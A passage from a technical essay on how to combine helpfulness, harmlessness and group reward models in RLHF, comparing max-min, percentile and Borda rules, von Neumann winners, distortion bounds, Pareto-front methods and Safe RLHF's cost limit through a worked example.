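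This could explain why, on mathematics with a 5% minority, the MaxMin-RLHF policy scored 0.687 for the majority and only 0.137 for the minority, even though the rule is meant to raise the lowest reward. If the minority reward model's scores happened to lie above the majority's, training would have treated the majority as worse off and raised the majority's reward instead. Alternatively, the minority's reward model may have been inaccurate. A log of which reward was lowest at each step would help to separate these explanations.

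In a third test, on dialogue, the majority's true score gave 30% weight to a public reward model for helpfulness and 70% to one for harmlessness, while the minority's counted only helpfulness. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the majority as the group with the lower reward because its average score was negative and the minority's was positive. But adding 1 to every harmlessness score would raise the majority's average by 0.7 and leave the minority's unchanged. With a 1% minority, their policy scored −0.329 for the majority and 0.017 for the minority, so this shift would make the majority the better-off group without changing either group's preferences between answers.

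### The lowest score in an ensemble

Some teams train several reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score as the reward. They do this to guard against errors rather than for fairness. If one model mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, another may score it low. As in MaxMin-RLHF, arbitrary score levels defeat this purpose. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points below the others', its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone. The problem is worse than in MaxMin-RLHF because the ensemble takes the minimum separately for each answer, so the arbitrary constants for different prompts never average out.

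*Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty on the sum of each training pair's scores, which gives every model in the ensemble a zero near the midpoint of the same pair. This is enough to make the models' levels comparable, even if both answers in the pair are terrible.

Taking the lowest reward leaves the models on different scales. If one model scores the better of two answers 1 and the worse −1, and another scores them 2 and −2, the minimum is 1 for the better answer and −2 for the worse. The model with smaller gaps between its scores therefore sets the reward for good answers, and the model with larger gaps sets it for bad ones.

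The penalty is also much less useful for combining helpfulness with harmlessness, because the midpoint depends on which answers annotators compared. Suppose both reward models learned about the car question from a single pair of answers, and the gaps between their scores for all four answers are correct. If the pair was A and B, the midpoints are 6.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, and subtracting them makes A the max-min choice. If the pair was A and D, the choice is B, and if it was C and D, the choice is C. In practice the two reward models usually learn from different pairs, which makes the levels even harder to compare.

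The experiments used ensembles of five models and compared the minimum with the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Even with the penalty, the minimum was generally slightly worse than the alternatives, though it slightly beat the mean for smaller models on a summarisation task. Ensembles did better when their models differed more from one another. On the same task, picking the best of several summaries by mean score beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time when the reward models were pretrained separately and 87.3% when only their fine-tuning differed. Picking with a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

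No way of combining the scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. After the policy was trained for helpfulness with an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, while roughly 8% of the answers in the comparison data were. Each reward model gave lists high scores, so the lowest score was also high.

### Gains, regret and shares of the range

We can remove the arbitrary zeros by measuring each reward from a chosen point. One option is to measure its gain over the reference policy, which then serves as the disagreement point. Another is to measure regret, which is how far the reward falls short of the best it could reach if the team trained on it alone. A third is to rescale each reward so that its worst available answer scores 0 and its best scores 1.

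The table applies each to the car question one answer at a time, with a reference policy that gives all four answers equally often.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner if harmlessness scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lowest gain | −1.28 | **−0.08** | −1.75 | −3.75 | B |
| Smallest largest regret | **2** | 3 | 6 | 8 | B |
| Highest lowest share of the range | 0 | **0.6** | 0.25 | 0 | B |

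Adding a constant to either reward changes none of these numbers, but changing a reward's units changes all of them except the share of the range. Tripling harmlessness changes the winner under regret, while under gains the multiplier must be above 23 to change the winner from B to C.

**Measuring gains over the reference policy** treats the starting model as a fair baseline and aims for the same improvement in points on every reward. Improving a reward on which the starting model already does well counts as much as improving one on which it does badly. As with Nash bargaining, a cautious starting model leads to a cautious choice. With the previous section's starting model, which refuses 70% of the time, C wins instead of B.

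**Regret.** This asks every reward to give up the same number of points relative to what it could have had. Wang and colleagues argue that max-min needs normalisation because a reward that is lower than the others on every answer largely determines the policy. They subtract

β·log E[exp(r/β)]

from each reward, where the average is over the reference policy's answers to the prompt. As in the opening section, this is the highest value of the RLHF objective for that reward alone, and subtracting it leaves −β·KL(π‖πₖ), where πₖ is the best policy for reward k. Maximising the lowest value therefore means finding the policy whose largest divergence from any of the single-reward policies is as small as possible.

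The solution multiplies together powers of the single-reward policies,

π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^λ₁ · π₂(y)^λ₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1,

so a team that has already trained those policies can find the weights without more reinforcement learning. For the car question with β = 1, λ₁ is about 0.42, and the policy gives A 51% of the time, B 30%, C 13% and D 6%. Both rewards then fall 1.06 short of their best.

The result fixes only the zero point of each reward's scale, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a shared scale. If we triple the harmlessness scores, the shares become 29%, 38%, 23% and 10%. Using regret gives more weight to rewards with large gaps, and those gaps may reflect only that the annotators were consistent.

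In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a bargaining rule that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the disagreement point. If we set the disagreement point at the worst score on each reward and allow mixtures of answers, the rule picks B 97% of the time and C 3%. Each reward then averages 61% of its range. The rule satisfies Nash's other conditions, but it replaces his independence condition with the requirement that if new options let one side do better whatever the other side gets, that side must not end up worse off.

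This assumes that the best available answer is equally good on every reward and the worst is equally bad, as Lockhart assumes for moral theories. It also makes the choice depend on irrelevant answers again. If we remove A, B becomes the least harmless answer available, its share of the harmlessness range falls to zero, and C wins.

### A reward that is hard to please

A common objection to max-min is that one reward can control the policy because its scores are low or noisy, even if little is at stake. The pancake recipes, which differed by up to 6 points in helpfulness but only 0.06 in harmlessness, show how the three measures handle this. For simplicity, we assume that the starting policy picks a recipe at random, and we ignore the KL penalty.

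- With gains, no mixture of recipes improves both rewards, so average helpfulness stays at 3.
- With shares of the range, each reward ends up halfway between its worst and best scores. Average helpfulness again stays at 3.
- With regret, harmlessness can never fall more than 0.06 short of its best, so it hardly matters. Average helpfulness rises to 5.94.

Regret is the best of the three here, because hardly anyone would give up a better recipe for a difference in harmlessness that annotators can barely detect. But regret can go wrong in the opposite direction, because a reward with inflated gaps has the largest regret on most answers and so dominates, as helpfulness did in the car example.

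Averaging each reward over many answers before taking the minimum cancels most of the random error, but not the systematic error. If the policy finds answers that the lowest-scoring reward model overrates, that model's reward rises and training shifts to another model, even though the first model's group may be no better off. More data for the weakest reward model helps, and so does borrowing data from other groups, as SharedRep-RLHF does.

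A team can also give the lowest reward extra weight while still counting the others, by using the isoelastic family from the previous section with a moderately negative α. At α = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which scores B at 1.94 and C at 1.95 on the raw car scores, so a small improvement in B's helpfulness would put B ahead. But like the product, it needs positive scores and a meaningful zero.

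Someone who cares about fairness between groups may reply that a low-scoring group should have this much influence. The group may be hard to please because existing models have always served it badly, and a rule that ignored it would repeat the mistake. This is a serious argument if the low scores reflect how the group's members fare. We can't tell this from Bradley–Terry scores, but asking each group to rate individual answers as acceptable or unacceptable would provide some evidence.

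The fairness argument is much weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, since qualities of an answer can't be treated unfairly. A team might still use max-min to avoid answers that are very bad in either respect, but it would first have to decide which helpfulness scores are equivalent to which harmlessness scores.

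## Combining rankings and percentiles instead of scores

A team can match levels of helpfulness and harmlessness by rank. If one answer is more helpful than 90% of a set of reference answers, and another is more harmless than 90% of them, the team treats the first answer's helpfulness as equal to the second's harmlessness. This works even if the scores have no meaningful zero or unit, because ranks depend only on the order of the scores.

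To find an answer's percentile on a reward, the team samples answers y′ to the same prompt from a reference policy and works out what share of them y beats, counting a tie as half:

F(y) = P(r(y′) < r(y)) + ½·P(r(y′) = r(y)).

If g is an increasing function, g(r(y′)) is below g(r(y)) exactly when r(y′) is below r(y). F therefore stays the same if we triple the scores, add 10 to them or exponentiate them, even if we transform the scores differently for each prompt. Using F removes both the arbitrary constant C(x) and any difference in scale between prompts.

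With percentiles, β also has the same effect for every prompt and reward model. If ties are rare, the percentiles of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the reward model. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for a single percentile reward then has an average percentile of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 1.30 from the reference policy on every prompt. *InfAlign* calibrates a single reward in this way before training.

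### Adding percentiles is a Borda count

If the reference set is the four answers to the car question, an answer that beats k of the others on a reward gets k Borda points and a percentile of (k + ½)/4. Adding percentiles across rewards therefore ranks the answers in the same order as adding Borda points.

| Answer | Helpfulness points | Harmlessness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
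| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All four answers tie because each step from A to D gains one place on harmlessness and loses one on helpfulness. In the original scores, going from A to B gives up 3 points of helpfulness for 1.2 of harmlessness, while going from C to D gives up 2 points of helpfulness for only 0.1 of harmlessness. A team might well accept the first trade and refuse the second, but the two trades look the same in the ranks.

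Weights don't bring the compromises back. When two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders, an answer with percentile p on helpfulness has percentile 1 − p on harmlessness, and its weighted total is

w₁·p + w₂·(1 − p) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)·p.

This is highest for A if w₁ is larger and for D if w₂ is larger. B and C can at best tie for first, whereas each wins a weighted sum of raw scores for some value of λ.

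Multiplying the two percentiles, or taking the lower one, does favour answers near the middle of both rankings. Both p·(1 − p) and min(p, 1 − p) are highest when p is closest to ½, so B and C tie for first. But none of these rules distinguishes a serious conflict from a trivial one. The pancake recipes, whose harmlessness scores differed by at most 0.06, get the same percentiles as the car answers.

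### The reference answers still matter

Although percentiles have no unit, they depend on the reference set, and changing that set can change which answer wins. Suppose we add a fifth reference answer with a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of 1, perhaps a muddled version of B. B beats it on both rewards and gains two points, while A, C and D each beat it on one reward and gain one point, so B now wins. If the fifth answer instead has a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 1.5, like a vaguer version of C, only C beats it on both rewards, and C wins.

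Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. When there are only two rewards and they conflict, an answer can gain this advantage only from reference answers that it beats on both. The percentile sum therefore favours answers that have worse versions of themselves in the reference set, and a language model may produce many of these for the kinds of answer it gives most often.

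Halpern and colleagues also explain a way to reduce the influence of near-copies when fitting a Bradley–Terry model. They weight each candidate answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers in a crowded region count for less. A team could weight its reference answers the same way before calculating percentiles, but the result would depend on the measure of distance it chose.

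How often the reference policy gives each answer matters even more for products and minimums. The earlier starting model refuses 70% of the time and gives A, B and C 10% each, so the helpfulness percentiles are 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.35 for D, the refusal. D's percentile is now the closest to ½, so D scores highest under both rules. If the percentiles were calculated from the current policy's answers, they would also shift during training, as batch statistics do.

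### Ranking whole policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting rules to policies instead of answers, in tasks where an agent chooses an action in each of a series of states. They treat each person's reward as a vote. In principle each person could rank all the policies, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and there are infinitely many randomised policies.

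Their solution first represents a policy as a list of how often it is in each state and takes each action there. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, called the state-action occupancy polytope. A person's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state-action pair, so the policies that the person likes less than π all lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. π's rank is the share of the volume on that side, which equals the chance that the person prefers π to a policy drawn uniformly at random from the solid.

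The car question is a simple case with one state and four actions, which are the four answers. The polytope is a tetrahedron with one answer at each corner, and every other point is a mixture of the answers. The table gives the share of the tetrahedron's volume that each answer beats.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 100% | 81% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmlessness | 0% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
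| Sum | 100% | **119%** | 109% | 100% |

The answers are no longer tied. Comparing an answer with mixtures uses the relative sizes of the gaps within each reward, which choices between lotteries reveal. Changing either reward's zero or unit doesn't change the table, but applying most other increasing functions to a reward would. The table also depends on the list of actions. Adding an exact copy of A would cut B's share on helpfulness to 60% and raise its share on harmlessness to 67%.

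Alamdari and colleagues use these volumes to adapt several voting rules:

- **Borda** picks the policy with the highest sum of shares. For the car question, that policy gives B 73% of the time and C 27%.
- **Approval** counts how many people place the policy above a set share of the volume, such as 90%.
- **The proportional veto core** lets any x% of the people veto x% of the policies. To find such a policy, each of n people in turn strikes out the 1/n of the volume that they like least.
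- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest share as high as possible, which amounts to max-min on percentiles. For the car question it gives B 70% of the time and C 30%, and each reward places this policy above 60% of the volume.

For any number of people, there is provably a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the polytope's volume. The polytope's centre of mass is one such policy, but it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and better policies usually exist.

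The veto, approval and quantile rules may leave many policies to choose from. Alamdari and colleagues then choose the one with the highest total reward, so the final choice may still require a common scale.

#### Experiments and limits

The experiments simulate an inspector who can check one of five warehouses at each step. An unchecked warehouse can go from normal to risky and then to an incident. Each person cares about some of the warehouses, and the penalties for incidents differ between people by a random factor that can reach 20 when there are five people. The table gives averages over ten simulated cases. The Gini index measures inequality between people, with 0 meaning equality, and the geometric mean is higher when nobody does badly. Both measures use each person's rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1.

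| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Lowest reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The volume-based rules did much better than the two that use raw rewards, and the sum gave one person almost no weight. But the measures of success rescale each person's range, which favours rules that don't depend on units. Alamdari and colleagues don't report results for a sum of range-normalised rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the volumes add to ordinary normalisation.

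Each rule took under ten minutes to run with 243 states and 6 actions, after up to two hours of sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard when approval requires beating more than 7/8 of the volume, and it is not known how hard the exact Borda rule is to compute. Alamdari and colleagues expect that problems with more than thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms.

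A language model has far more states than this, because every partly written answer is a state. Policies drawn uniformly from its polytope would also make a poor standard of comparison, because nearly all of them would write gibberish, and any sensible answer would beat them on helpfulness. Sampling reference answers from a trained model avoids both problems, but it makes the ranks depend on that model.

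### Win rates and von Neumann winners

A team can keep some information about gaps by using win rates. Instead of counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, it uses the Bradley–Terry probability that annotators would prefer y to y′, averages over the reference answers, and adds the averages for the two rewards. With the four car answers as the reference set, this gives:

| Harmlessness scores | A | B | C | D |
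|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **1.11** | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Tripled | 1.00 | 1.04 | **1.06** | 0.90 |

The tie disappears, but the annotators' consistency affects the result again. If their consistency rose enough to triple the harmlessness gaps, the winner would change from A to C.

C wins in the second row, but B would come first if we removed D. If we average the two rewards' win probabilities for each pair, B beats A, C and D 51%, 53% and 54% of the time, respectively. C has the higher total only because it beats D 65% of the time.

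A von Neumann winner doesn't depend on weak rivals in this way. It is a probability distribution over answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other distribution. If one answer beats every other, as B does here, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that answer. Removing an answer that has zero probability leaves the distribution a von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer also make no difference, but near-copies can, however close they are.

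Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as they did with the moral theories R, S and T. If three answers form a cycle with equal margins, the von Neumann winner is the distribution that picks each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a distribution by having it compete against versions of itself.

Zhong and colleagues build a von Neumann winner from several groups' comparisons. They estimate each group's win probabilities separately, combine them, and allow for errors where data are scarce. Their method doesn't require each group's preferences to fit a reward model, but it can still miss a compromise. In one of their examples, half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so a reward model trained on the pooled data can't identify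 the middle option. Averaging the two groups' win probabilities would leave the same tie. Learning each group's reward and multiplying the rewards, or maximising the lower of the two, selects the middle option.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved the bounds on distortion mentioned earlier in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the policy achieves the best average utility even in the worst case.

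As before, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η multiplies the gaps between them in the Bradley–Terry model. The exact lower limit with one comparison per person is

D = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

D is 1.08 when η is 1, and about 5 when η is 10.

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens at large utility differences. Suppose η is 10, and 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.01. The 4.8% choose the special option almost every time it appears, and a stronger preference could barely raise that rate. Everyone else's slight preferences are enough to offset theirs, so every comparison splits about evenly. The special option has about five times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

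Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, whatever the reference policy, the choice of pairs or the limit on KL divergence. With no limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion is at most D², or about 25 when η is 10.

#### RLHF with a limit on divergence

With a limit on divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. The cause is a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. Suppose η is 10 and people hold these views:

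| Share of people | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If nearly all the comparisons involve y₃, the scores of y₁ and y₂ depend on how often each beats y₃. Both almost always lose, but y₂ wins slightly more often because of the tiny minority, so y₂ gets the higher score. Suppose the reference policy almost never gives y₃, and the limit keeps the trained policy from giving it much more often. RLHF then chooses y₂ over y₁, although y₁ has 500 times the average utility and would win 73% of direct comparisons with y₂.

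*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, argues that this case is unusual. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which keep scores within set limits. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference policy gives it. Over a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to η·B, up to logarithmic factors. If the compared answers are drawn from the reference policy, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. The paper concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy is extreme.

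This seems like a good defence of RLHF for teams that collect comparisons on their own model's answers. It is weaker for teams that reuse an old dataset, since their current model may rarely write the kinds of answers that people compared.

#### Groups within the population

A method can do well on average and still give some people bad results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to models that take a user's groups as input, such as age group or level of expertise. Its method, GLHF, keeps one distribution over answers for each group and mixes the distributions for people who belong to several. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion of at most D for every group at once, compared with the best single distribution for that group.

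They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one error-free comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving a random coffee gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which optimises for the whole population, left the worst-served group worse off than no training. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers.

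Losses in practice can be far below the worst case. D is infinite for error-free choices. With simulated errors at η = 4, D is 2.07, but GLHF's distortion for the worst-served coffee group was 1.09. However, both tests had very few options, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings.

#### The scale behind the ratio

Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 is weaker than the field's usual assumptions, because it doesn't require everyone's best option to have the same utility. But the ratio still depends on where zero is set. In the example with one special option, adding 1 to every utility would change nobody's choices but would lower the ratio from 5 to 1.04.

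Gölz and colleagues define distortion for people. Applying it to reward models requires deciding how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of the other. Suppose a team uses Borda points for the car question and breaks the four-way tie in favour of D. If a point of harmlessness counts as much as a point of helpfulness, the best answer is A, whose total of 8 is 4 times D's total of 2. If the two rewards' ranges count equally instead, the best answer is B, and the ratio is only 1.2.

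## Mapping the trade-offs and setting limits

Every rule so far produces one compromise between the rewards. A team can put off choosing a compromise by training a range of policies, from very helpful to very harmless, and picking one after seeing how they behave. Or it can set a limit on one reward and raise the other as far as that limit allows. Neither approach requires the team to decide at the start how much of one reward is worth a unit of the other, but the units still affect which policies the team finds and what its limits mean.

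### One front, different weights

Rescaling a reward leaves the Pareto front unchanged, but it changes which point on the front each weight leads to. The table shows which answer to the car question has the highest weighted sum at each of five helpfulness weights, with the remaining weight on harmlessness.

| Scores | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | C | A | A | A | A |
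| Harmlessness tripled | D | C | B | A | A |
| Each reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | D | C | B | A | A |

On the raw scores, B (the general method) wins only when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.19 and 0.29, so it never wins at any of five evenly spaced weights. A team looking at the first row might conclude that the model can only refer people to a locksmith or give complete instructions. After range normalisation, B wins between 0.48 and 0.62, and each of the four answers wins at one or more of the same five weights.

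A team can also search the front without normalising the rewards. If the first two runs produce C and A, the next run should use the weight at which they tie, 0.24. Any answer between them that wins at some weight also beats both of them at this one, as B does. Rescaling a reward changes the weight at which C and A tie, but the search still finds B.

Some points on the front never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a fifth answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1.4 for harmlessness. It is on the front because no other answer is at least as good on both rewards. But a policy that gives B two thirds of the time and C one third averages 4 and 1.43, so at any weights either B or C has a higher sum than the fifth answer. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this, because it rescales the mixture's averages too. Max-min can pick the fifth answer if we triple the harmlessness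 scores, because its lower reward is then 4 and B's is 3.6. Fan and colleagues give this as one reason to optimise a nonlinear rule directly instead of choosing from policies trained on weighted sums. A team that cares only about average rewards loses nothing by missing the fifth answer, since the mixture is equally helpful on average and slightly more harmless.

### Producing a front with fewer training runs

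The direct method is to train one policy for each setting of the weights. A small change in the weights can change the policy greatly, so the team needs many training runs and a lot of compute.

#### Interpolating parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained only one policy per reward, all from the same starting model. They then averaged the networks' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

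θ = a·θ₁ + (1 − a)·θ₂.

A team can try any value of a between 0 and 1 without more training. The method relies on the two networks staying close enough that, on each reward, the blended network scores at least as well as the average of their scores, weighted the same way.

This held in their tests on text, images and simulated walking. With LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, they compared the blended front with one from separate runs by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the blended front and 0.340 for the separate runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the blended front and 1.186 for the separate runs, so blending two training runs did about as well as doing many. In the walking task, a policy trained on an equal-weight sum of the rewards was slightly better than the blends.

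Averaging parameters involves no reward scores, but the result still depends on their units, because the units affect how far each policy moves in training. If a policy has one adjustable number for each car answer, interpolating its parameters gives exactly the policy that a weighted sum of the rewards would produce. With β = 1, an equal blend of the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists gives the four answers 63%, 26%, 8% and 3% of the time. Tripling the harmlessness scores before training the second specialist moves it further from the reference policy, and the same blend then gives 28%, 38%, 24% and 10%.

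Rame and colleagues found that, for image captions, setting *a* to the user's weight on the first reward was close to optimal. The two rewards, BLEU and ROUGE, both measure word overlap with human-written captions. With rewards in unrelated units, the best *a* could be far from that weight.

#### Multiplying probabilities

MPO, introduced in the section on max-min, multiplies powers of the specialists' probabilities instead. A team can also choose the powers itself, as fixed weights that add up to one. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the same policy as training on the weighted sum if the specialists are optimal and share β and a reference policy. The exchange rate is then also the same. The combined model needs all the specialists in memory, whereas a blended network is no larger than one of them.

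They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the three goals. The blended network used equal weights, MaxMin-RLHF used rewards standardised by their mean and deviation, and MPO used the weights from its own max-min objective. The table shows how often language model judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, excluding ties.

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
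|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soups | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soups | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings, by 1.5 points at β = 0.1 and 3.1 points at β = 0.5. Part of this lead may come from its weights, since the blended network used equal weights. At β = 0.1, the blended network did better than MPO on two of the three goals, and all three methods made the model less helpful than before.

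#### Fitting the policy to comparisons

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation) replaces reinforcement learning with a loss on comparisons. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which uses the fact that an optimal policy determines its reward up to a constant for each prompt:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + C.

If r is the weighted sum w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂, we can solve for the helpfulness reward r₁. For two answers, let G be the difference in log(π/π₀) and Δ₂ the difference in harmlessness. The gap in helpfulness is then

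(β·G − w₂·Δ₂) / w₁.

MODPO first trains a harmlessness reward model, which supplies Δ₂. It then adjusts the policy until this formula predicts the annotators' helpfulness comparisons as well as possible. Each pair of weights needs its own run, but a run is about as simple as fitting a reward model. The noise in the annotators' comparisons sets the unit of helpfulness, while Δ₂ keeps the harmlessness model's unit. Tripling the harmlessness scores therefore has the same effect as tripling w₂, as in an ordinary weighted sum.

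#### Conditioning on the weights

A single network can also cover the whole front. For each prompt, training draws random reward weights, includes them in the input, and scores the answer by the corresponding weighted sum of the rewards. Users can then choose their own weights after training. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, describe this as harder than training a separate policy for each set of weights.

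The rewards' units determine how much the network trains on each compromise. If training drew weights uniformly and used the raw car scores, A would be the best answer for 71% of the draws, B for 10%, C for 14% and D for 5%. After range normalisation, the shares would be 38%, 13%, 32% and 17%. Wang and colleagues note that Rewards-in-Context, a related 2024 method that writes rewards into the prompt, standardises each reward first.

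### Comparing two fronts

The most common measure of a front is its hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area of all the points that are better than a chosen reference point and no better than some policy on the front. If one reward and the reference point's value for it are both multiplied by 3, every such area is also multiplied by 3, so the ranking of fronts doesn't change.

Suppose one method finds answers A and B, another finds B and C, and the reference point is −1 on both rewards.

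| Harmlessness scores | Reference point | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, −1) | **16.2** | 15.3 |
| Tripled | (−1, −3) | **48.6** | 45.9 |
| Tripled | (−1, −1) | 30.6 | **33.9** |

If the reference point stays in place, the ranking reverses. The choice of reference point matters even without rescaling. Moving it to (0, 0) on the original scores reduces A's contribution to zero, and the second method wins by 7.4 to 6.

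Measures based on distance, however, depend on the scales. On the raw scores, A is the closest answer to the ideal point, which combines the best helpfulness of 8 with the best harmlessness of 2. After we triple the harmlessness scores and move the ideal point to match, B is the closest. Tripling also changes the spacing, with the step from A to B going from 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the step from C to D.

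Rame and colleagues also took the best weighted sum of rewards for each set of user weights and averaged it over weights drawn uniformly. This measure depends on the rewards' units in the same way that training a conditioned network does. On the raw car scores, a method that found only A would be optimal for 71% of users. A simpler measure, which rescaling the rewards cannot change, is the share of one front's policies that some policy on the other front beats on both rewards.

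### Picking a policy from the front

One formula for choosing a point on the front picks the one farthest from the straight line joining the front's two ends. For the car answers this is B, and rescaling either reward doesn't change the choice. But the formula is equivalent to adding range-normalised rewards with equal weights, so it assumes that the full range of helpfulness on the front is worth as much as the full range of harmlessness. Choosing the policy closest to the ideal point is more arbitrary, because the result depends on the units of the rewards.

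A better use of a front is to have people read answers from several of its policies and choose which one they would rather release. They can do this without knowing what a point of either reward means, and their choice implies a range for the exchange rate. If they prefer B to both A and C, a point of harmlessness is worth between 2.5 and 4.29 points of helpfulness to them. As with swing weighting, they are judging specific changes instead of the general importance of harmlessness.

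Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training is more transparent than having engineers fix it beforehand, and that it lets different users have different models. They also warn that such models could reinforce users' biases, and they favour personalisation within bounds. Someone still has to set those bounds for everyone by deciding how close to the ends of the front users may go.

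### A limit on harm

A limit suits a team that can say what is acceptable but not how much helpfulness an extra point of harmlessness is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a helpfulness reward model r and a cost model c, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Annotators compared answers for harmfulness and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss includes the usual comparison term, plus

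−log σ(c) for an unsafe answer and −log σ(−c) for a safe one.

As with DeepSeek's safety scorer, these labels give the scale a meaningful zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this. They limited the average instead:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ L.

The limit L was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Because L limits the average cost, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of 6, the average is −3, so the policy meets the stricter limit even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

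#### The multiplier is an exchange rate

To enforce the limit, they trained the policy on

E[r] − λ·(E[c] − L),

where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. One point of cost offsets λ points of helpfulness, so λ is the same kind of exchange rate as in the car example. After each step, log λ changes by α·λ·(E[c] − L), where α is a small learning rate. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 points below it lowers λ to 0.92.

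Suppose a team sets a minimum average harmlessness for the car question and wants the most helpful policy that meets it. The table ignores the KL penalty.

| Minimum harmlessness | Best policy | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17% A, 83% B | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 57% B, 43% C | 4.29 |
| 1.95 | 50% C, 50% D | 20 |

If a team raises the minimum harmlessness score only from 1.5 to 1.95, the policy gives up helpfulness at a rate of 20 points per point for the last bit of harmlessness. This corresponds to a weight λ of 20, which the team might never have chosen directly, so it should check λ at the end of training. If it sets the minimum at 2.5, which no answer reaches, λ grows without limit and the policy refuses every time.

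#### Which units the limit needs

The limit depends on the zero and the unit of the harmlessness scale, but not on the helpfulness scale. Tripling the helpfulness scores triples λ and doesn't change the policies in the table. (If there were a KL penalty, this would also weaken it, as tripling a single reward does.) If we triple the harmlessness scores and keep the minimum at 1.5, the policy gives A 58% of the time and B the rest. If we instead add 10 to the original harmlessness scores, every answer meets the minimum and the policy always gives A.

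The safety labels fix the zero, and some limits need nothing more.

| Limit on cost | What it needs | If all costs triple |
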